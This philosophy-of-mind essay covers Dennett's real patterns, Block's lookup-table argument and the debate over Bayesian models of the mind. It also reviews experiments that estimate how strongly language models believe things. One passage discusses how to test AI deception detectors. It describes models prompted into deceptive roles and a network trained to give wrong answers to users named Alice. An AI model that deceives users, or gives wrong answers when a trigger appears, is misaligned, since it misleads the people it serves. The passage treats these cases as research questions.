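Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses a simpler example to explain what the designer got right. A program prints 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, alternating ten black and ten white so that each picture has five black bars, and then flips some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The message can be shorter if it reads "ten black, ten white, repeat, with the following exceptions". If nine dots are wrong, and naming one of 900 positions takes ten bits, the exceptions take only 90 bits. An efficient code needs about 730 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but when half are wrong, mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the message.

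Dennett counts a pattern as real if using it to describe the data takes fewer bits than listing the data in full, even if nobody has thought of that description yet. By this test, a picture of bars with half its dots wrong does not contain the bar pattern, even though the same program also prints pictures in which the bars are clear.

One can apply this test to a fitted cognitive model. Suppose a participant makes 100 choices between two machines, and the receiver of the message already knows the model's equations and which rewards each choice brought. Listing the choices takes 100 bits. A model that assigns probability $p$ to a choice allows a code that spends about $-\log_2 p$ bits on it. If the model gives the actual choices a typical probability of 0.64, they cost about 64 bits. Stating a learning rate and an inverse temperature adds about 3.3 bits each, for a total of 71. This total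 is the BIC, the usual score for comparing models, converted into bits:

$$\frac{\text{BIC}}{2\ln 2} = \frac{k}{2}\log_2 N - \log_2 L$$

The pattern the model describes is therefore real by Dennett's test. In the earlier example with four choices, the best fits shortened the description by about 0.6 of a bit, less than it takes to state the learning rate, so those choices contain no such pattern. But the test is easy to pass. A model that merely repeats recent choices may pass it on the same data, and passing it doesn't imply anything about how the participant chose.

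Dennett accepts that several patterns can be real at once. Suppose two observers, Brown and Jones, each have a scheme for ascribing beliefs and desires to Ella. Both schemes predict her well, and both observers treat the failures as noise, but the schemes disagree about some of her decisions, including important ones. If neither observer can improve his scheme by studying its failures, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes. Details from just before a decision might favour Brown, but using them means leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. A realist about inner states would reply that this evidence should decide the matter. Researchers can collect such evidence from a language model, so the disagreement has practical consequences.

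### Between instrumentalism and realism

Unlike a plain instrumentalist, Dennett holds that the patterns exist whether or not anybody uses them. In *True Believers* he imagines Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics alone, including every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If the Martians fail to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, he argues, they have missed something objective.

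Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that no one will find by cutting an object open. Dennett also defines his "lost sock centre" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. This point is just as well defined, but only the centre of gravity helps to represent real forces. Dennett called his position "mild realism" and declined to say whether it was a sort of instrumentalism or a sort of realism.

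Christian List, a philosopher who applies the intentional stance to AI, thinks Dennett's account still depends too much on interpreters. List (2025) writes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that agency, on Dennett's definition, appears to be "largely in the eye of the beholder". List would ask whether there are good explanatory reasons to regard a system as an agent. Dennett had already answered part of this complaint by arguing that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is a matter of fact.

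The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a realist, objected. He argued that if a belief that it is raining makes someone take an umbrella, an inner state that represents rain must cause the action. He held that beliefs are sentences in a *language of thought*, physically present in the brain, with parts that correspond roughly to words. He considered cases like the chess program, where no such state exists, to be derivative, and thought they could not explain why belief talk works in the central cases.

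Dennett replied that causes need not be inner sentences. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour or lettering. This is ordinary experimental evidence of a cause, and the cause is easiest to describe in terms of what people come to believe. Describing beliefs can therefore support interventions as well as predictions.

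Dennett made a second set of striped pictures by a different process. He scattered black dots in clusters around five positions, with no sharp edges. Then he applied a filter that repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the colour of the majority. This created edges, and the result looked much like bars with noise on top. Fodor thought the mind worked like the original printing program, with a clean pattern inside and noise added on the way out. The filtered pictures show that a fairly clean pattern can also come from a process that contains no bars. Dennett thinks natural selection can similarly produce creatures that follow good rules of thought without representing them, just as it produced wings that conform to the principles of aerodynamics.

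These replies allow that Fodor may have been right about people. In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct, because a brain of limited size can deal with an unlimited range of situations and human language was the only known model of a system that could do so. He insisted only on separating two empirical claims: that behaviour contains the pattern, which he considered beyond doubt, and that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. Language models have since weakened the argument that only an inner language could work, because nobody built one into them, although training may have produced something like one.

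### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues against the idea that behaviour alone can make something intelligent. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's keyword program of about 200 lines imitated a psychiatrist so well that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore considers a stricter definition, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say.

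He then imagines a machine that meets the definition. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply for every point in every possible hour-long conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the matching reply. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it has no more intelligence than a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. Block allows that this process could differ from ours, so Martians who thought in a quite different way could be as intelligent as we are.

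Dennett answered, in a 1985 essay on the Turing test, that nobody could build the machine. If a judge makes 30 remarks, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, the table needs $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that converses well must therefore work out its answers in some more compact way. Block had already replied that his argument needs only a conceivable machine, and I think that is correct as a point about what the word "intelligence" means. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, rejects Block's argument on other grounds and holds that what matters is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its processing.

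In studying an actual system, the size of a lookup table matters more than whether we can conceive of one. In a task with two slot machines that each either pay or don't, a trial can go in four ways, so a table for the fourth choice needs only 64 lines, one for each possible history of three trials. It could reproduce the Rescorla-Wagner model's choice probabilities exactly without keeping a running estimate of each machine's value. A table for the hundredth choice would need $4^{99}$ lines, about $4 \times 10^{59}$. No language model can store that many, so it can't be using a table of complete histories on a long task, though it could be using another method, such as counting wins. If the task is short or famous, the network might have memorised the answers.

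### Whose belief is it?

*Interpretationism* is the general name for views like Dennett's. In a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman summarise it as the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. It remains open how accurate the predictions must be. It is also unclear what counts as "the system", because the same network takes part in millions of conversations at once and can speak as a pirate in one and as a doctor in another.

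Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. The network produces text that suits some character, and ordinary words like "believes" apply to the character. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model can answer just as consistently, but sampling its final answer again may produce a different object that also fits its earlier answers. An observer would have predicted the answers well by assuming that the player had an object in mind, even though nothing had determined which object it was. A model that reasons in writing before it replies could avoid this by noting down an object at the start.

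The role-play account makes it hard to classify even simple behaviour. This is a problem for testing lie detectors for AI systems, which requires examples that are definitely deceptive or definitely honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that researchers often obtain deceptive answers by putting a language model into a fictional scenario. It is then unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or following an instruction to play a deceiver.

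Another difficulty is that prompts sometimes seem to change what a model believes. A language model that denies in one conversation what it affirmed in another is lying if it still believes the original statement, but honest if the prompt changed its belief. People change their minds too, but they keep most of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. A chatbot without stored memories has only its weights and the text of the current conversation, so a paragraph of fiction can override much of what it learned in training.

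Smith and colleagues suggest testing how behaviour changes with the situation. A dog may whine at the door because it wants its owner to believe it needs to go out, or simply because whining has opened the door before. If it keeps whining at a clearly sceptical owner, the simpler explanation, that whining has worked before, gains support. Likewise, a network that developers have trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably reacting to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Researchers can vary a language model's prompt as often as they like, but Smith and colleagues think the right description may, in the worst case, remain underdetermined.

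Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein set a stricter standard in 2024, proposing four criteria for counting a language model's internal representation as belief-like. The representation should be *accurate* about matters on which the model is well informed. It should be *coherent*, so that a model that represents a statement as true represents its denial as false. It should be *uniform*, working the same way across subjects. And the model should *use* it, so that the model's output depends on the representation. The chess program's attachment to its queen does not meet this standard because there is no representation to assess. Good behavioural experiments can provide indirect evidence of coherence and uniformity, but whether the model uses a representation depends on what happens inside the network.

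### One number for sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turned the interpretationist definition into an experiment. If a language model has a degree of belief about something, one number should be enough to predict the model's answers to many different questions about it. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, and the model saw a short profile that included details such as age, blood pressure history and weight. In the social domain, the unknown was whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, which is what the players themselves try to find out, and the model read the game's transcript. In the scientific domain, the model had to judge which of two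 conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome.

For every case, the researchers put 16 separate prompts to each language model. These are the medical versions.

| Type of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Probability in five categories | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
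| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | A missed case is four times as costly as a needless screening |

The last three examples are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected result. At a probability of 20%, the bet has an expected gain of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so it is worth taking only above 20%. The other versions matched thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3% in the same way, so the researchers could separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording.

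Their statistical model gives each case a latent variable $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. The numerical probability report varies randomly around $z$, which fixes the scale. For each yes-or-no decision,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = a + b\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad b > 0$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ belong to the prompt and are the same for all cases. Together they determine the threshold, the value of $z$ at which yes and no are equally likely. The slope $b$ works like an inverse temperature. With a threshold of 0.2 and a slope of 2, a belief of 0.3 gives a 75% chance of yes, and a belief of 0.1 gives 16%. With a slope of 10, the chances are over 99% and under 0.1%, which is close to a strict rule.

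### What keeps the model from fitting anything

A single number can encode any behaviour if the rules for reading it are flexible enough. One could write a language model's 13 decisions about a patient as the digits of 0.1011001110100, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and use a different digit to predict the answer to each prompt. The fit would be perfect but would show nothing about belief. Smolin and Wilder prevent this by requiring $b$ to be positive, so that a higher $z$ makes yes more likely for every decision. They also assume that the 16 answers are independent once $z$ is known, so $z$ has to account for any correlation among them.

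These requirements come from decision theory. If $z$ is the belief of someone who approximately maximises expected utility, it should contain all the information about the unknown that affects the decisions, and a stronger belief should always favour the same option. The researchers tested the information requirement separately by checking whether a decision still helped to predict who actually had the disease after accounting for $z$. For highly capable models, the decision added little, with relative violations below 5%.

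Smolin and Wilder's remaining safeguard was to predict answers they had not used to estimate $z$. They used about 80% of the cases to fit the constants and decide when to stop fitting, and the rest for testing. For each test case, they estimated $z$ from the three probability reports alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated $z$ from the decisions alone and predicted the reports.

They measured success mainly by concordance. For pairs of patients in which the language model recommended screening for only one, concordance is the share of pairs in which that patient had the higher prediction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Concordance for highly capable models was between 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers.

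Adding a second latent variable, or letting the response curves bend, made almost no difference to the predictions. This is useful evidence against the possibility that the simple model succeeded by ignoring some other quantity behind the answers. The model also seems to capture a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because in each domain 500 values of $z$ and about 40 shared constants capture much of the information in 8,000 separate answers, although the researchers did not measure this compression in bits.

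### Unseen prompts and weaker models

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to types of prompt that they had not used to fit the statistical model. They replaced the separate constants with a single pair for all framings, so that a decision depended only on the gap between $z$ and the threshold implied by the prompt. They then fitted the model to two of the three framings and predicted the third, for example using thresholds and costs to predict bets. They did the same with domains, and finally changed both the framing and the domain. For the most capable language models, the ranking score stayed close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions were worse when Werewolf was the new domain and the researchers estimated $z$ from the probability reports.

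Weaker models did much worse in both tests, and performance broadly followed general capability. Their decisions still tended towards yes as $z$ rose, but the relation was weak and noisy. Their accuracy fell further in the harder test because a shared formula works only if a language model responds alike to equivalent prompts, and weaker models often did not. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

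Smolin and Wilder do not conclude that the weaker models lack beliefs. If a language model gives an event a 60% chance and then refuses a bet at two to one, its answers contradict each other when taken literally. But both answers may depend on the same underlying quantity, with a different scale for each kind of question. For the strongest models, the scales nearly agree. Asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that the researchers obtained from all the other answers together.

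The results for some weaker models also leave out many cases, because the researchers kept a case only if they could read all 16 answers. This rule excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

### The network or the conversation

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the network or to one conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Across 30 cases per domain, about half of the variation in answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A decision was easier to predict from other answers given after the same reasoning than from answers given after different reasoning, though the latter still helped.

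So the weights and the case do not fully determine the belief, and part of it forms during a conversation. This is consistent with the role-play account, on which the network has no single fixed opinion about each case. But the experiment did not vary the character the model was playing, so it can't show whether a persona keeps its beliefs from one conversation to another.

### Which claims the experiment supports

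The experiment clearly supports the summary claim for capable models, one of the four claims that a fitted number can be used to make. It also supports a disposition claim more strongly than most learning-rate studies do, because constants fitted in some framings and domains predicted decisions in others. The disposition is to answer different questions about a case as though from one degree of belief. The degree of belief is less stable than the disposition, since it can change with the reasoning.

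The state claim, that something inside the system corresponds to $z$ and affects its choices, does not follow. The network might have separate routes from the patient's profile to each kind of answer, all giving similar weight to age and blood pressure, so that their outputs would agree without any shared quantity. The prompts also told the language model to give its reasoning before answering, so it may have written down an estimate and compared it with the threshold. In that case the quantity did exist and affected the choice, but as a phrase in the transcript. Smolin and Wilder themselves say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They see their work as specifying the behaviour that studies of a network's internal activity should then try to explain.

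The update claim remains untested. Each prompt presented all the evidence about a case at once, so the answers don't show how a belief changes with each new piece of evidence.

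## The dispute over Bayesian models of the mind

Smolin and Wilder inferred a language model's degree of belief from its answers. Psychologists have been doing the same with human behaviour for much longer, using models that describe perception, movement and reasoning as calculations with probabilities. People's judgements of size, speed and distance are often close to the results of such a calculation. The most developed argument in cognitive science between the as-if and realist readings is over whether this match is a reason to think the brain carries out anything like the calculation.

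### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A picture of a shaded disc, bright at the top and dark at the bottom, could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. People see a bump. In a Bayesian model, the *prior* is the probability of each possibility before the evidence comes in, the *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and the *posterior* is the probability of the possibility given the evidence. Bayes' rule connects them, for a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$:

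$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Suppose bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above 90% of the time. A bump lit from above has a prior probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and a dent lit from below has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Either would produce this picture, and nothing else would, so the posterior probability of a bump is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

The same rule works for quantities. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson published a model of motion perception with a prior that favours slow speeds, since most things move fairly slowly. In a simplified version, the prior and the likelihood are both bell curves, and the estimated speed is

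$$\hat{v} = \mu + K(m - \mu), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

where $m$ is the speed the senses measure, $\mu$ is the average speed under the prior, and $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ are the variances of the measurement and the prior. Let $\mu$ be 0, $m$ be 10 and the prior variance be 100. With a sharp, high-contrast image the measurement variance might be 25, so $K$ is 0.8 and the estimate is 8. With a faint image it might be 100, which gives an estimate of 5. Faint objects do seem to move more slowly than sharp ones, and the full model accounts for several other motion illusions as well.

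This formula has the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with $K$ in place of the learning rate, but here two uncertainties determine $K$. A realist about this model therefore believes that the visual system somehow registers how reliable its own measurements are, which is more than a learning rate of 0.8 would imply.

### The argument from success

The philosopher Michael Rescorla defends the realist reading in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024). On his account, the prior and the likelihood are mental states. Together with the sensory input, they cause a posterior, or something close to it, which in turn causes the estimate. An instrumentalist accepts only that the model describes the relation between input and estimate.

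Rescorla argues that in any science, when a theory explains a range of phenomena well, that is some reason, though not proof, to think it is approximately true. The success of modern physics, for example, supports belief in subatomic particles. A few philosophers, such as Bas van Fraassen, reject this inference in every science. Most instrumentalists about Bayesian psychology accept it in physics, so they need a reason to treat psychology differently, and Rescorla finds their reasons weak.

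He asks for more than a good fit. When people have to reach a remembered target by keeping track of their own motion, they often go too far. The traditional explanation is that the brain is a "leaky integrator", which adds up speed over time to get distance but loses some of the total along the way. In 2018 Kaushik Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues proposed instead that a prior expectation of slow speeds makes people underestimate how fast they are going. If a virtual scene has fewer visible elements on the ground, visual motion becomes a less reliable cue, so the slow-speed prior should make people overshoot more, while a leak should have the same effect as before. People did overshoot more, and the Bayesian model also correctly predicted that they would stop short of very distant targets.

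This is better evidence than a high likelihood score, because the experiment could have produced the opposite result. However, it counts against the leaky integrator and not against instrumentalism, because a system that lowered its speed estimates whenever the visual signal was poor would also overshoot more in the sparse scene, without representing any probabilities.

### Evolution and the pea plants

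Ned Block, who imagined the conversing lookup table, has proposed a reason to treat psychology differently. Behaving as Bayesian rules require is valuable to an organism, so evolution should strongly favour such behaviour. But selection acts on the behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. Similarly, in Friedman's argument, competition rewards profitable firms however they set their prices. Training may also reward a neural network's behaviour regardless of how the network produces it.

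Block's example is an experiment that Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh published in 2016. They divided the roots of each pea plant between two pots with the same average level of nutrients. The level stayed constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low.

To see why this is sensible, suppose a plant needs 5 units of nutrients. If the average is 8, a constant pot always supplies enough, while a pot that alternates between 4 and 12 falls short half the time. If the average is 3, a constant pot never supplies enough, but a pot that alternates between 0 and 6 supplies enough half the time. Under expected utility theory, the plant should therefore avoid risk in the first case and take it in the second. The plants behave as if they represented each pot's average and uncertainty,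 but Block is confident that they don't represent either, because they have no nervous system. He concludes that the same may be true of human perception.

Rescorla agrees about the plants but denies that their case parallels that of the mind. Root growth responds to the objective probabilities of nutrient levels, which the experimenters set. This response implies nothing about subjective probabilities, the degrees of belief that a Bayesian model posits. A machine could react to how often a biased coin lands heads without having beliefs about the coin. No one has also offered a Bayesian model of root growth with a stated prior and likelihood, let alone one that explains several phenomena. Rescorla compares the case to Dennett's example of a lectern, where attributing beliefs adds nothing to the physical explanation.

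That answer shows that the plants are not a counterexample, because they are not a case in which a successful Bayesian model turned out to be false. But it doesn't refute Block's general point. Rescorla accepts that a lookup table or a system trained by rewards could simulate Bayesian inference, and says only that he sees no reason for evolution to favour simulation over actual Bayesian inference. Block's point doesn't require evolution to favour simulation, because if selection favours neither method, we should expect Bayesian-looking behaviour on either reading.

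Rescorla's remaining defence is that the mere possibility of an alternative does not count as a rival theory. The universe might behave as if there were subatomic particles without containing any, but physicists would take this seriously only if someone developed it into a theory that explained as much as theirs does. This demand is reasonable, but how well it defends his view depends on how hard it is to construct a rival theory in each case.

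### When the prior changes

Rescorla's second argument is based on how perception changes with experience. When what people see and touch implies that light is coming from an unusual direction, they soon begin to judge shapes differently. A realist can explain this by saying that the prior has changed to match the new surroundings. In the disc example, if the probability of light from above falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the posterior probability of a bump also falls to 0.4, and the same picture now looks like a dent. According to Rescorla, an instrumentalist can record the change but has no principled reason to expect it.

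Block replied in 2018 that whatever simulates the effect of a prior might also simulate the effect of changing it. Rescorla asks how, and points out that learning from rewards cannot explain every case. He cites a 2011 study by Frederike Petzschner and Stefan Glasauer in which participants travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their answers drifted towards the average distance of the session, so they overestimated short distances and underestimated long ones. They received no feedback except in a few practice trials, so they had no reward from which to learn the drift.

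But a simple rule without probabilities would also produce it. Suppose a participant keeps a running average of the distances so far and reproduces a blend of 80% of the latest distance and 20% of the average. If the average is 10 metres, a distance of 15 becomes 14 and a distance of 5 becomes 6. When the distances in the session change, the average changes too, without any feedback. This participant has an internal quantity that experience updates, so the results still count against a fixed table of responses. They support the claim that something inside tracks recent distances, but they don't show that it is a probability distribution. Rescorla notes that the Bayesian models also match how the size of the drift varies between situations, which a constant 20% would not, so a serious rival would have to be more elaborate than this rule.

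Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a more demanding test, which Colombo and Seriès discuss in *Bayes in the Brain* (2012). Someone learns two tasks, each with its own prior and its own penalties for errors. The experimenter then pairs the prior from one task with the penalties from the other. A learner who has stored the priors and penalties separately can recombine them and should do well almost at once, while one who has stored only a good response to each input has to start again.

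Colombo and Seriès found few experiments of this kind. One they name is a study of light direction by Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst (2004), in which the same experience changed judgements of both shape and lightness. Two separate tables of responses would not be expected to change together, but a single internal assumption about where light comes from would explain why both judgements changed. This is probably the best behavioural evidence for Rescorla's view, though the assumption might be one preferred direction rather than a probability for each direction.

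Evidence from the brain could do more to settle the dispute. A realist does not have to find a list of probabilities there, because a distribution can be represented in other ways. A bell curve, for example, is fully described by its mean and variance, and one proposal is that the spike counts of a population of neurons fix these two numbers. Another is that fluctuations in neural activity act as random samples from the distribution. Rescorla reports that no proposal is yet well confirmed. He also points out that this research presupposes a broadly realist view of the models, but that is not evidence that the research will succeed.

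### The case for instrumentalism at present

Colombo and Seriès base their argument on a well-known experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks (2002). Participants judged which of two ridges was taller by touch, by sight, or by both, and the experimenters varied the amount of visual noise. If the errors of the two senses are independent and bell-shaped, and the prior is flat, meaning that it favours no height over another, the best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable sense:

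$$\hat{s} = \frac{\sigma_T^2\, s_V + \sigma_V^2\, s_T}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2}$$

Here $s_V$ and $s_T$ are the heights estimated from vision and touch, $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are their variances, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the combined estimate. If a ridge looks 55 millimetres high and feels 50, with variances of 1 and 4, the best estimate is 54, with a variance of 0.8. If noise raises the visual variance to 4, the best estimate falls to 52.5. Ernst and Banks measured the variances with each sense alone and used them to predict performance with both senses together, and the predictions closely matched the results.

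Colombo and Seriès accept the result but deny that it shows how people combine the senses. The experiment compares performance with an ideal benchmark and gives no information about how the brain acquires, stores or transforms anything. Researchers also tend to choose priors and loss functions for mathematical convenience. For example, they often assume that the loss grows with the square of the error, because this makes the best estimate easy to calculate. Maloney and Mamassian had also shown that a learner using a lookup table and trained by rewards could combine cues optimally.

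The flat prior has no influence on the estimate, so the experiment tests whether people weight their senses by reliability, but not whether they have a prior. Yet two leading Bayesians called this experiment perhaps the most persuasive kind of evidence for the Bayesian brain.

Colombo and Seriès limit their instrumentalism to current models and accept that better evidence could overturn it. They would like researchers to estimate a prior and a loss function in one task and use them, unadjusted, to predict behaviour in another. They also want predictions about neurons. In 2006, for example, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues predicted that if the responses of certain neurons vary in a particular way, their response to sight and touch together should be the sum of their responses to each alone. Colombo and Seriès compare current Bayesian models with the equations for the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin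 and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations predicted a great deal, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this success was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind.

### Models that fit too easily

The argument from success works only if the models could have failed. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Bowers and Davis doubt that they could, because a modeller can alter the prior, the likelihood or the loss function until the model fits. In the motion example, suppose people had judged a speed of 10 to be 12 instead of 8. A prior centred on 20 would give that result, since 10 + 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 12. Bowers and Davis suspect that if the data had been different, researchers would have built a different Bayesian model and still concluded that people are close to optimal. They add that researchers rarely compare these models with simpler non-Bayesian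 ones, which often predict similar behaviour.

One example is the size-weight illusion, in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. People expect larger objects to be heavier, and a prior based on that expectation should make the larger one feel heavier, so some researchers called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". In 2016 Megan Peters and colleagues explained it with a Bayesian model that estimates the objects' relative densities. Rescorla cites this as a success, but a critic could cite it as an example of a theory that can be adjusted to fit any result. It would help to know whether the density model predicts anything new about other objects.

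In *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models*, Jones and Love (2011) distinguish "Bayesian Fundamentalism", which neglects psychological mechanism, from "Bayesian Enlightenment", which combines an analysis of the best solution with an account of how the mind reaches it. They consider only the second theoretically promising.

Bayesians do not entirely agree in their replies. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use the models and had not tested the approach against specific alternatives. In their view, a solution's being optimal supports a teleological explanation, one that explains behaviour by the purpose it serves. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that in practice researchers also treat a model's success as evidence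 that people are optimal. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, makes the plainly realist proposal that children have representations that work as causal models of the world, and that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which they learn them.

The most practical reply is that an optimal model is only a starting point. Zednik and Jäkel's *Bayesian reverse-engineering considered as a research strategy for cognitive science* describes researchers who begin with the best solution to a task, adjust it to fit what people do, and then look for an algorithm and a neural mechanism. In their example, participants sort bars into two equally common categories. Bars average 10 centimetres long in category A and 12 in category B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The best strategy is to answer B whenever a bar is longer than 11 centimetres, but real participants would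 switch from A to B more gradually as the bars get longer.

A modeller has several ways to account for this. Participants might match their answers to the posterior probability, so that at 11.5 centimetres, where the probability of B is about 0.73, they answer B about 73% of the time. Or they might apply the 11-centimetre rule strictly but misjudge lengths, with typical errors of about 0.8 centimetres. Both adjustments fit the same answers, which is Bowers and Davis's worry. But they are also claims about the process, and further experiments can distinguish them. Giving participants a ruler should remove the gradual switch if they misjudge lengths, but not if they match the posterior. This flexibility is most harmful when researchers stop once a model fits. Zednik and Jäkel concede that there are no firm rules for choosing adjustments, and that different researchers may arrive at conflicting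 explanations.

Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, use Bayes' rule itself to show why rivals matter. Let $h$ be the prior probability that a Bayesian theory of the mind is true, and suppose that the theory guarantees some result. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of the same result if the theory is false. After the result, the probability of the theory is

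$$\frac{h}{h + \alpha(1-h)}$$

If $h$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the probability rises to 0.81. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, because some other theory would probably have produced the same result, it rises only to 0.32. Ten such independent results would raise it to 0.55, so Rescorla is right that success across many phenomena counts for more. Colombo and colleagues question whether the results are independent and whether the theory guarantees any of them without extra assumptions.

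They also argue that $h$ itself should be fairly low, because the true theory might turn out to use another mathematical framework for uncertainty, such as imprecise probability, which replaces single probabilities with ranges. In some experiments a rival does better. For example, when people interpreted one ambiguous picture just after another, the first changed their answers about the second in a way that breaks an ordinary law of probability, and a model with the mathematics of quantum theory predicted the effect. But showing that a framework could accommodate a result is not enough to explain it. Colombo and colleagues do not supply the detailed rival that Rescorla asks for in the case of the motion illusions and the navigation experiments, so these cases give little reason to lower $h$.

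### Black boxes and realism

Much of this debate treats a model of inputs and outputs as instrumentalist and a model of inner mechanisms as realist. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* (2023), argue that what a model describes is a separate question from whether to believe the description, so one can be a realist or an instrumentalist about either kind of model.

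| | Realist | Instrumentalist |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | The system really performs this function, and that helps to explain its behaviour | The function is a convenient summary |
| Mechanistic model | The brain carries out roughly these steps | Talk of priors in the brain is a useful fiction |

Williams and Drayson trace the confusion partly to the idea that only mechanisms explain. Biologists explain why some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years by noting that this minimises overlap with the cycles of other species. The explanation can be true without describing anything inside a cicada. Williams and Drayson also reject the idea that Marr's computational level is inherently instrumentalist. A description of what a cash register computes leaves out its cogwheels, but it does not imply that the register has none or that it only seems to add. They also argue that realism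 about Bayesian inference does not require neurons that explicitly encode probabilities.

This weakens one of Colombo and Seriès's reasons, but not the lookup-table objection. An experiment that omits the process does not show that its model is a mere tool, just as, in Mäki's terms, leaving out part of the truth is different from saying something false. Realism about a black-box model is also weaker than the state claim. Someone can hold that people really weight sight and touch by their reliability, and that this explains their judgements, without believing that anything in the brain stands for a variance. So when a paper describes its position as realist, it is worth checking whether the realism is about the function or the states.

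### What authors write

In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026) tried to measure where researchers stand in this dispute. They collected 6,858 passages from 210 articles on Bayesian cognitive science, published between 1983 and 2025, and had three language models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, score each passage for realism from 0 to 100. The most common of the scale's seven grades was "Weak Realist", with 67.9% of passages, followed by "Moderately Realist", with 18.3%.

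The name "Weak Realist" is misleading because it covers scores from 11 to 27, well towards the instrumentalist end, and under the instructions it includes passages that only describe or apply a model. Many of these authors may not have been taking a position. Only 1.4% of articles kept to one grade throughout, while 59.5% contained passages from four or more grades. Switching between stronger and weaker claims is thus normal in this field, as it is in papers that fit learning models to language models.

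Articles on perception and movement scored 39.2 on average, compared with 30.4 for articles on high-level cognition such as reasoning. The difference agrees with Rescorla's judgement that Bayesian models have succeeded most in perception and motor control, although both averages are below the midpoint of the scale.

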